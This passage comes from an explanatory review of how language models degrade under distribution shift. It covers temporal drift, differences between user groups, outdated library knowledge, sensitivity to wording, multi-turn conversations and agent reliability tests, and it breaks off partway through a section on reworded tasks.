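Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues then looked for similar brittleness in ordinary language models. They took 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and lengthened each with one to six extra clauses. A question about boxes of crayons, for example, might gain another four boxes with six green crayons each. They tested ten openly available models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and all ten got worse as the questions grew longer. Some mistakes resembled the sorting errors, in that a model dropped a number from a sum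 or used it twice. One model listed the right nine numbers but counted a 48 twice and answered 640 instead of 592.

This is much weaker evidence than the training experiments. The added clauses make the questions harder as well as different. In one original question, three flocks of sheep add up to 260 animals. With six more clauses there are nine flocks, most of them several times the size of another, and the total is 327,720. Even a model with no special weakness would do worse on the longer version. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will solve 94% of three-step problems and 83% of nine-step problems. The team did not control the ten models' training data, so they can't show that the longer questions were further from it, and they say the result doesn't prove a shared mechanism. All ten models date from 2024, and finding out whether newer ones are still brittle in this way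 takes tests that perturb finished models.

### Fine-tuning on real users' prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, controlled part of the training data while using real requests. The requests came from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers use their conversations. Each record includes the time and an anonymised internet address, which gives a rough location and stands in for the user's identity. Seegmiller and Preum kept only the first prompt and reply from each English conversation, which left 479,000 pairs.

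Suppose the researchers want to know how a model trained on prompts from Tokyo does in California. They fine-tune one copy of a base model on prompts from Tokyo and OpenAI models' replies to them. They fine-tune another copy, the *oracle*, on prompts and replies from California. Both copies then answer the same 100 Californian prompts, none of which the oracle has seen. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads each pair of answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.

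They did this in 192 settings of three kinds. For time, they split the collection into 12 equal slices, which they call months, and tested models on prompts from later months than the training data. For user groups, they sorted people by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. For geography, they compared nine cities, states and regions, including Moscow, Michigan and Paris. They fine-tuned 81 models in all, starting from Llama3-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

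They also measured how similar the training and test prompts were, mainly with a score called MAUVE. This method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and groups prompts with similar numbers into clusters. It then compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets, by mixing the sets in varying proportions and calculating how far each set is from each mixture. A score near 1 means the sets contain the same kinds of prompt in similar proportions, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

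| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random split) | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The paper sometimes rounds the loss rate for user groups to 88%. The results in each row add up to slightly less than 100%.)

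### What a lost comparison means

The three loss rates average 73%, which the paper's summary describes as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the share of comparisons that the model lost, not a fall in accuracy. If the oracle's answers all deserved 8.0 out of 10 and the other model's all deserved 7.9, a perfect judge would record a loss rate of 100%, although the answers would be only about 1% worse. The *excess loss* is more informative because it measures the size of the gap rather than only how often there was one. It is the extra prediction error of a model trained on other data, compared with one trained on data like the test data.

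Older training data were a slight disadvantage. In the comparisons across time, models trained on newer data won 44% and models trained on older data won 37%, while two equally good models would each have won about 41%. The disadvantage tended to grow as the gap between training and test months widened.

The results for user groups and regions are far more lopsided. In these experiments, the judge strongly and consistently preferred the model fine-tuned on a group's own prompts, and the model fine-tuned on another group's prompts won only 2% of comparisons. Differences in the quality of the training data can't explain this. WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models, so some groups may have received better replies, but Seegmiller and Preum tested each pair of groups in both directions. A model with better training data would have won on both groups' prompts, and models tested on the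 other group's prompts would then have won about half of the comparisons overall. A bias towards answers in a certain position can't explain the results either, because it would have tilted the time results as well.

### Why similar groups lost more often

This advantage was surprisingly large between user groups. Their prompts were the most similar of the three kinds by MAUVE, yet models lost twice as often across groups as across time. User groups were also similar in their overlap of words and phrases, at 0.49 compared with 0.57 for random splits, and the fine-tuned models predicted the wording of another group's prompts as well as that of randomly chosen ones. Tokyo and California show the same mismatch. Their prompts had a similarity of 0.54, equal to the average on the time axis, but the model trained on Tokyo data lost 77% of its comparisons in California.

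Seegmiller and Preum suggest that different groups may think about and use the model in systematically different ways. In what they describe as an exploratory reading of 90 pairs of prompts, they found that frequent users often reused templates, while occasional users asked for a wider range of things. The explanations below are inferences from the study's design and examples, and its experiments don't distinguish between them.

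The most important caveat is that the two models' training data overlap in the comparison across time, but not in the comparisons across user groups and regions. For a test on month 5, one model might be trained on months 0 to 2 and the oracle on months 0 to 5, so half of the oracle's examples come from the same months as the other model's. If the test is on month 11 and the older model's data run up to month 10, only a twelfth of the oracle's data comes from the additional month. Two models with such similar training can't differ much. Comparing the 44% with the 87% therefore doesn't establish that time matters less than who the users are. A model trained only on old prompts might lose to an oracle trained only on recent ones far more often than 44% of the time.

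Repeated prompts may also have helped the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they don't say that they separated the two sets by user. The oracle could therefore have trained on near copies of test prompts, written by the same person from the same template. In the regional examples they print, both Pennsylvania prompts ask for scripts about college sports and both Massachusetts prompts ask for "vividly detailed" stories, which hints at this kind of repetition. If a few heavy users supplied much of a region's data, the oracle was learning those people's habits more than the region's. Templates are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the loss rate varied little from group to group and was high even for people who sent few prompts.

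Language could explain some of the regional difference. The study was meant to use only English, but one of the printed prompts from Paris is in French, so the filter must have let some non-English prompts through.

The judge may have magnified the oracles' advantage. GPT-4o was the only judge, and Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that AI judges have known limitations. If one group's replies tend to be short and plain while another's use headings and bullet points, each oracle learns its own group's style. A judge influenced by style could then prefer the oracle nearly every time, even when both answers contain the same information. A panel of human raters, or questions with answers that can be checked, would show how much of the advantage comes from content rather than style. It would also help to compare two models trained on random splits of the same data, which ought to win equally often.

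The model with 14 billion weights lost about as often as the one with 7 billion. Each model competed against an oracle of its own size, so the similar loss rates don't show whether size helps with unfamiliar users. The larger model may have given better answers to everyone and still have lost to an equally large oracle.

Each of these models also learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, nearly all from one place, one group or one period, whereas the makers of commercial assistants can draw on many kinds of user at once. The result applies most directly to a company like the retailer, if it fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' conversations. When a new kind of customer arrives, a few thousand of their prompts could be more useful than a larger number of old ones, as the theory of mixing old and new data also suggests.

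## Tests and training runs on dated text

Researchers were measuring how language models age before chatbots became common. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of news or scientific abstracts. In each pair, one model's text ended in September 2017 and the other's included 2018 and 2019. On new articles from those two years, the first model's *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, was 6% to 16% higher, and the gap was wider for later articles. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, on examples from different years and tested each version on the same material. A five-year mismatch lowered scores by up to 40 points out of 100 at identifying a politician's party from a tweet, but by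 only about 1 point at guessing the star rating of a review. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) also found that some tasks showed no decline. All of these models are long obsolete, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current ones.

### How much web text changes from year to year

Thomas, Block and Goldblum studied the subject again, with newer models and far more data, in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They found drift in three collections of web text, which all start in 2013 and come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To measure the drift, they summarized each document's meaning as a set of numbers and averaged these for each year. Over time, the average for a single collection moved about as far as the distance between two of the collections in 2013, so the year of a text can matter as much as the choice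 of collection.

Some of this drift comes from changes in the archive rather than the web. In 2017, Common Crawl began to cover more sites, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The mix of topics changed more sharply that year than in any other. The amount of text that a detector classified as probably written by AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the other trends had started years earlier.

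To see whether the drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of each collection and tested the models on text from different years. They measured the excess loss,

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the average prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has an error of 2.7 on other 2015 text and 2.9 on 2020 text. It seems to have lost 0.2. But if a model trained on 2020 text has an error of 2.8 on 2020 text, half of that increase comes from 2020 text being harder to predict, and the excess loss is only 0.1.

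In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. One reason is that nobody can write about events that haven't happened yet. Another may be that old pages stay online, so a crawl from 2020 contains many pages written in 2015.

Another possible reason, unrelated to the direction of time, is that later pages are more useful for training. Subtracting $L(t,t)$ corrects for how hard each year's text is to predict, but not for how useful it is as training material. If later pages are more useful, models trained on them will do relatively well on earlier years, and models trained on earlier pages will do relatively badly on later ones. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) found a sign of such a difference in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*.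 A model trained on text up to 2021 scored 71.7% on general language tests when its final stage of training used text from 2021, and 73.2% when that stage used text from 2024.

Developers face the harder direction because they can only train on past text. But they also train on many years of it at once, so results from these small single-year models don't measure how fast a commercial model declines.

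### Why a model can be out of date before its cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends. Fabre and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of the world can fade years before that date. They trained two models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion text fragments each. One received its text in the usual random order, and the other in chronological order.

Their test has 7,167 questions about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The wrong options are mostly people who held the post in other years, so knowing who has coached the team isn't enough without knowing when. The model trained in random order did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and little better than guessing on 2024, although its training text ran to 2024. The model trained in chronological order did best on recent years. Copies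 saved at the end of each year's text did best on questions about the year just before that text ended.

Fabre and colleagues suggest that repetition explains the difference. A fact from 2015 has had much longer to appear on web pages than a fact from last year, so when the training text is in random order, the old answer outweighs the new one. In chronological order, the newest text comes last and has more influence on the final weights, but the model loses some knowledge about earlier years. Both models did equally well on general language tests.

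The comparison is flawed because the random-order text covered 2020 to 2024, while the chronological text covered 2018 to 2025. Pages from 2025 may have helped the chronological model answer questions about 2024. But copies of that model saved before it reached the 2025 text showed the same pattern, so the order of the text probably matters. Chronological order was still far from a full remedy, since the final model got only about 58% of the 2024 questions right when choosing between two options.

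The openly available models Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, from 2024 and 2025, all did worse on more recent facts. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall but declined in the same way. These were base models of modest size without web access, so a commercial assistant that searches the web may not show this decline. Still, a cutoff date is best read as the latest date for which a model might have information.

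### Three reasons for a falling score

Thomas and colleagues also tested finished models on 12 sets of dated questions covering medicine, patents, court cases, software security and other fields. They gave two of these sets to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026, with web access and extended reasoning turned off. One set, SCIDOCA, contains paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2012 and 2025 with the citations hidden, and the model has to pick the cited papers from a list. The other, StreamingQA, asks about news articles from 2007 to 2020. With more recent material, both models did worse on SCIDOCA and better on StreamingQA.

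The opposite trends show that a score which changes with the date of the questions doesn't necessarily measure outdated knowledge. The list of options in SCIDOCA contains the papers cited anywhere in the source paper. If recent papers cite more work than older ones did, the model has more options to choose from and the task is harder. StreamingQA ends in 2020, long before GPT-5.6 appeared, so the improvement there can't come from a model running out of knowledge at its cutoff. Perhaps the web simply contains more about the later stories. (Both explanations are guesses that the study did not test.)

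A model can score lower on questions from after its training cutoff for three reasons. It may lack facts it needs, the later questions may be harder, or the earlier questions may have leaked into its training text and inflated the earlier score. An invented example shows how to separate these causes. A model scores 80% on published questions from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones. It scores 75% on unpublished questions of the same kind and period as the earlier ones, so leaked questions account for 5 of the 15 points. A second model, trained in the same way on text that also covers the later period, matches the first on the unpublished questions and scores 72% on the later ones. The first model's missing facts therefore account for 7 points, and harder questions account for the remaining 3.

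Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because they have no second model that differs only in its training period. They usually compare scores from before and after the cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that this check is uninformative. They studied *backtests*, in which a model predicts events whose outcome the tester already knows. Four leading models seemed to show leakage even on questions about events settled after their cutoffs, whose answers they could not have memorised. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

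Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate leakage from this legitimate advantage or from real skill. A tester needs outside information, such as a set of comparable questions known to be clean. When they planted leaked answers in one of two otherwise matching models, their method detected the leak, and it detected none on clean questions. It also found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had suggested it. A tester can check for a single missing fact more easily by putting the fact in the prompt and seeing whether the answer improves.

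### Using old scores to predict new ones

A company that rents a model cares more about how well it will do next month than about why its score changes. Most published scores average over questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues compared this historical average with *persistence*, which predicts that the next period's score will equal the latest one. They counted 19 models, made up of 13 open models and six of those run again in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

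| Prediction method | Average error, next year | Average error, next month |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Persistence | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Persistence cut the error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. Chronos-2, a program for forecasting any series of numbers, did better still. These gains were about one point or less, but gains were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, where persistence reduced the average monthly error from 15.5 to 8.5 points.

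Scores also became steadily less useful for predicting new results as they aged. On LiveCodeBench, a month's result differed from the score a year earlier by more than twice as much as from the score a month earlier.

When the scores were yearly, better predictions led to better choices between models. Persistence and Chronos-2 roughly halved the number of times the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one. In one task, sorting research papers by subject from their titles, the historical average led to choosing Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was best in ten of them.

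With monthly scores, however, persistence predicted better than the historical average but chose worse. Invented scores for two models show how this can happen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the past two years | 80% | 79% |
| Last month | 70% | 71% |
| This month (not yet known) | 71% | 70% |

Questions were unusually hard in the last two months. Persistence is off by only one point for each model's score this month, while the historical average is nine points too high for both. Because its error is the same for both models, the historical average still ranks them correctly, with A first. Persistence wrongly ranks B first because B happened to score slightly higher last month.

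Thomas and colleagues checked for this by splitting each prediction error into the average error across all 19 models and a remainder specific to each model. Only the remainder can change the ranking. For monthly predictions, removing the shared part shrank persistence's advantage over the historical average from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3%. Chronos-2 improved the monthly choice, but persistence didn't, probably because a single month has few questions, so chance can easily reverse the order of two similar models. An average over years evens this out.

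All of these forecasts are retrospective. The 19 models came out in 2024 and 2025, and most of the questions are older, so the models could usually have read about the events of the "next year" in training. The results are therefore better evidence of how questions change than of how models perform after release. LiveCodeBench comes closer to deployment. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's cutoff, persistence still reduced the error by 39%, so leaked problems can't explain the whole advantage.

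The retailer's engineers should record the date of every test conversation so they can see whether last year's results still predict this month's. They should not switch models based on one good month.

### Whether newer training data helps

The drift formula from learning theory implies that a learner should sometimes discard old data. Thomas and colleagues tested this by training some models on all web text up to a given year and others on only the last five years of it, then measuring how well each predicted the following year's text. The models trained only on recent text usually did better on general web pages and on PubMed, a database of medical research. On papers from arXiv, a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, neither approach had a clear advantage.

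Giving finished models a short further round of training on a single year of papers also produced mixed results. The most recent year was always the best choice for medical papers, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv papers. Five-year-old text did worse than current text in both fields.

Recent examples helped most clearly in a security task. The National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, labels each flaw by the type of weakness that caused it. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict this label from the flaw's description, using examples either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. With the same number of examples, training on the latest year alone raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.63 percentage points over training on all earlier years, and it helped in all 20 combinations of year and number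 of examples. This is a good reason to spend a limited budget for expert labels on recent cases. But the experiment didn't compare recent examples alone with the same examples plus older ones, so it doesn't show that a company should discard old labels it already has.

Luu and colleagues had found earlier that fresh labelled examples help much more than further training on unlabelled text from the right period. Unlabelled text may not show that the correct answer has changed. The most common answer can also change. In Luu and colleagues' data, Republican politicians wrote more than twice as many of the tweets as Democrats in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a classifier that favoured the more common answer in 2015 would have favoured the less common one in 2020.

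### Old answers in rewritten passages

Over time, people also reword facts that have not changed. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied this using reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia passages. They replaced each passage with versions that volunteers had since edited and that still contained the answer, then measured how similar each version was to the article in the model's training text. This required access to that text, so they used eight open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, all small by current standards.

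Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. In one sharp drop, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 71.1% with the most similar passages to 12.5% with the least similar. People who answered a sample of the questions from four of the six sets did not consistently do worse, which suggests the edits had not made the passages unclear. Accuracy fell less on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on questions whose answers the reader can look up in the passage.

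The 12.5% score on BoolQ is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wu and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. For yes-or-no questions, this leaves mainly those on which the model's own guess is wrong, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero. The low score therefore suggests that the model often kept its original answer when the passage was unfamiliar, but the study doesn't test this inference. The passages also weren't assigned at random, so the least similar ones may differ from the others in ways that the human readers didn't notice.

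If larger and newer models behave the same way, any system that supplies current documents to an older model has a problem. New documents differ from the training text, and the model has to rely on them over what it learned before.

### Software libraries and the limits of looking things up

Programmers rely on *libraries*, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain and change. Libraries are the clearest case of concept shift, because a new version can make a previously correct answer fail. For example, older versions of Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, let programmers set the smoothness of a certain chart with an option called `bw`. Version 0.13.0 replaced it with two options, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for such a chart in version 0.13.0. The model used `bw` and failed the test.

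Their collection has 328 problems of this kind from 26 Python libraries. Each problem names the version to use, and the testers run the model's code with that version installed. The best commercial models solved only 48% to 51% of the problems, and they did worst on newly added features.

Nearly all of these versions came out before the models' cutoffs, most of them between 2021 and 2023. The models therefore fail less because they lack facts than because they confuse the versions they remember. A later cutoff wouldn't necessarily help, because it would give them more versions to confuse.

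Misra and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models. In the first, known as *retrieval*, a search program picked three pages of library documentation and added them to the prompt. In the second, a model whose code failed a simple test received the error message and tried again. Separate hidden tests determined the final score.

| Model | No help | With documentation | With error message and retry |
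|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

For these five models, documentation removed 12% to 19% of the failures, and error messages removed 23% to 36%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so part of the shortfall comes from the search rather than the models. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done with all of the pages. Error messages have the advantage of concerning the exact line that failed, though the simple test may also reveal some of what the hidden tests check.

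Searching the web was less successful. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems unaided. As an *agent*, a system that takes several steps by itself, it solved 44% to 47%, depending on which of three search tools it used. GPT-4o solved 49.1% unaided but only 24% to 34% as an agent with search. The agent software may have caused that drop, since the agents were not tested without search. Letting the agents run their code helped in most cases, and raised GPT-4o to 50% with one of the search tools.

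Libraries released after a model's cutoff are a different problem because they are missing from its training data. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that *LibEvolutionEval*, an earlier test covering eight libraries, found lower accuracy on recently released versions. Documentation for the right version improved the results. That test scored models' completions of existing code without running the code. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces a stricter test, which runs each program under both an old and a new version of the library and discards any task whose solution works under both.

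Even the small models in *Mind the Gap* could use new information when it was in their context. When a news article contained a word that was new or had been rare in the training text, the models' perplexity on that word was about 695 at its first appearance and 76 at its second, provided that the first was still in context. Otherwise the word remained hard to predict at its second appearance, with a perplexity above 2,700. Likewise, a current document can help with a request only if the system fetches it, and the models in Misra and colleagues' tests still failed on many problems when the system tried to fetch one.

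## Tests that change the wording, the numbers or the surroundings

A customer who wants to leave the retailer's delivery plan might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". A tester can send the assistant both versions and compare the results to find out whether the wording matters. Researchers call this a *perturbation test*, in which they keep the task, change something that should not matter, and score the same items with and without the change.

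Testers have to repeat the original version of a task as well as the altered one, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. If an assistant with an 80% chance of success on every task gets the same request twice, it will succeed once and fail once in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If rewording also changes the result in 32% of cases, the wording probably made no difference.

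How much a change matters to the shop also depends on how often it occurs. If casual spelling lowers accuracy by 10 points and a fifth of the shop's customers spell casually, its overall accuracy falls by two points. The test measures only the 10-point drop, so the shop has to use its own records to find what share of its customers spell casually.

### Format and wording

From 2023 onwards, several groups, including Sclar and colleagues, reported that small differences in phrasing could change a model's test score substantially. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

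Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused much of this. Some testers check only which option the model gives the highest probability, not what it writes. Others use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed format, so a model can lose the mark for writing "the second one" instead of "B". To test their suspicion, they wrote 12 versions of the instructions and tried them on seven models with six sets of questions. They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

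Most of the variation disappeared. Under the old scoring, the small open model Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful answer-checking program for mathematics gave results as steady as the judge's, so automatic scoring causes this problem only when it is crude.

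However, the average hides some sensitivity to wording. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions from each set, using one model per set. The verdict was the same for all 12 versions of the instructions on 73% of the questions. On the rest, the model was right with some versions and wrong with others, and these gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the verdict stayed the same on only 52% of questions. Hua and colleagues treat the overall agreement as evidence that wording matters little. That is a fair conclusion for ranking models, but it is less reassuring for a customer whose phrasing happens to produce the wrong answer.

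All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several are small. Crude scoring probably exaggerated the effect of wording in early reports, but wording still affects newer models when they work as agents.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school-level word problems into templates in which the names and numbers could change while the method of solution stayed the same. Models solved fewer problems when only the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Many readers took these results as a sign that the models were matching memorised patterns.

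A small decline after a change of numbers has two simpler explanations, one of which is chance. Suppose a model answers 100 original problems and one variant of each. It solves five originals but fails their variants, and fails two originals but solves their variants, so its score falls by three percentage points. If changing the numbers had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, would still happen 45% of the time.

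The new numbers may also be larger. Multiplying 67 by 48 is harder than multiplying 7 by 8, for people too. A model that fails only on the larger numbers has trouble with arithmetic, which a calculator would fix, but it may still understand the problem.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tries to separate these explanations. For each language model, it tests statistically whether the variants still make a difference after accounting for differences in problem difficulty. It then tries four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two using code, on the models that decline significantly. It also tests how much of the decline larger numbers can explain. A decline is evidence of brittleness only if it remains after such checks.

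Errors caused by adding an irrelevant sentence are harder to dismiss, because the sentence doesn't change the numbers in the problem. But it may mislead some people too, since readers expect every detail in a school problem to matter. Testing people on the same problems would show whether only models make this mistake.

These scores come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long calculations before they answer. The effect on those models of changing only the numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence is best treated as unknown. The longer word problems that Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues used don't test this, because their added clauses changed the answer and made the problems harder.

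### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Customers rarely put everything they want into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model receives the same information bit by bit. The researchers cut instructions from existing tests into pieces, which they call *shards*. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a snowball fight. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

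In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready. The user then gives the other facts one message at a time, in an order that suits the conversation. A person would ask for the missing numbers or wait for them. A model that answers as soon as it has the 20 and the 60 will give three hours, and must correct that answer when the user mentions the melting.

Laban and colleagues did this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task and 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini played the user, and they ran every conversation ten times. As a control, they also gave each model all the pieces at once, as a list. These are the average scores of GPT-4.1:

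| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

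Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks compared with the original instruction. They fell by only about 5% when the pieces were given as a list, so cutting up the instructions had not removed much information. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

The models tended to answer too early, filling in missing details with guesses, and then kept relying on their first attempts when they received new facts. Experiments with GPT-4o support the idea that the earlier conversation lowers performance. On four of the tasks, it averaged 90.9 when given the list and 59.1 when given the information piece by piece. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, its score recovered only to 76.6. That message contained everything in the list, so the remaining gap of 14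 points must come from what preceded it. The retailer could apply this finding by having its software collect a customer's details and send them to the model in a fresh prompt.

Laban and colleagues conclude that the models can still do the tasks, and that the loss comes mainly from their becoming less reliable. For each instruction, they compared a near-best run (the 90th percentile of ten) with a near-worst run (the 10th percentile). In the piecemeal conversations, the near-best scores fell by 16%, while the gap between near-best and near-worst more than doubled.

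This split is less informative than it seems, because four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has a near-best score of 100. If its successes fall from ten to four, that score stays at 100 and the gap grows from 0 to 100. Almost any moderate fall in the success rate would therefore look like a loss of reliability.

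Laban and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated conversations differ from real ones. They think real conversations would go worse, because the simulated user always supplies all the facts in the end and never wanders off the subject. Other features of the set-up make the task harder for the model, which isn't told that more facts are coming and gets at most one piece per message. In a smaller experiment with two models, though, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

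### Whether newer models still get lost

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models still answer worse when a question arrives in pieces, whether they work alone or from retrieved documents, as the retailer's assistant does. Retrieval improved the answers, but with every retrieval method in the study they remained worse than answers to questions asked whole. This is partly because a search based on half a question finds different documents from a search based on the full question. A highly capable model could lose its entire advantage over a weaker one when questions arrive in pieces, so the retailer can't choose between models by testing them on questions asked in a single message.

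*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studies conversations in which users change their minds, either revising a detail or switching to a different request. Models also received the same final task in a single message. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower in the conversations than with the single message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had more difficulty when a conversation combined several kinds of change. On software-repair tasks, some agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 allowed tool calls before finishing.

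Letting a model reason for longer may help more than it did in 2025. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares models in long conversations with their thinking mode on and off. All five model families scored higher with it on, by between 7.1 points (Kimi K2.5) and 14.0 points (Qwen 3.6 Plus). The gains were smallest on items that required the model to refrain from acting, which the model failed to do in the snowball example. The comparison doesn't show whether the gap between conversations and single messages narrowed, since thinking might raise both scores equally.

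Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models misunderstanding what users mean, not to a lack of ability. In an experiment that fits this view, *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold off while facts were missing and then answer as they would have answered a complete request. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests given piecemeal from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned its final answers from its own answers to complete requests, so it already had much of the ability it needed. However, the test sets were small, and the training doesn't address users who change their minds.

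### Disturbing an agent

An agent can stumble over more than the user's words. It calls other software, reads what comes back and acts on it, and any of these steps can change. Rabanser and colleagues built their reliability tests around four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- *Robustness* is the share of its accuracy that it keeps when something around the task changes.
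- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- *Safety* covers how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

They leave safety out of their overall score because a rare disaster would vanish in an average.

The general assistant tasks come from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and handles refunds for a simulated airline passenger. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

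The team had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed formats in the surroundings without changing the content, for example by renaming the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Finally, they made 20% of tool calls fail at first, mostly with timeouts and error messages.

Most agents coped well with the last two kinds of disturbance, but the tests were mild. According to Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with 20 calls, it has a 65% chance of never seeing one. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent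 would cope if its tools broke down.

The format changes were also limited, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they left out migrated databases and new versions of software interfaces. Renaming a field is an input shift, and a capable model can guess what the new name means. When a software library changes how a function works, the model has to know about the change, and the models that Misra and colleagues tested often did not. Harmless format changes appear to be a minor problem for current agents, but their response to larger changes is mostly unmeasured.

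Rewording did more damage. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where the team publishes its scores, gives the share of accuracy that each agent kept on the reworded tasks, averaged over the two benchmarks. The figures have generally risen between generations:

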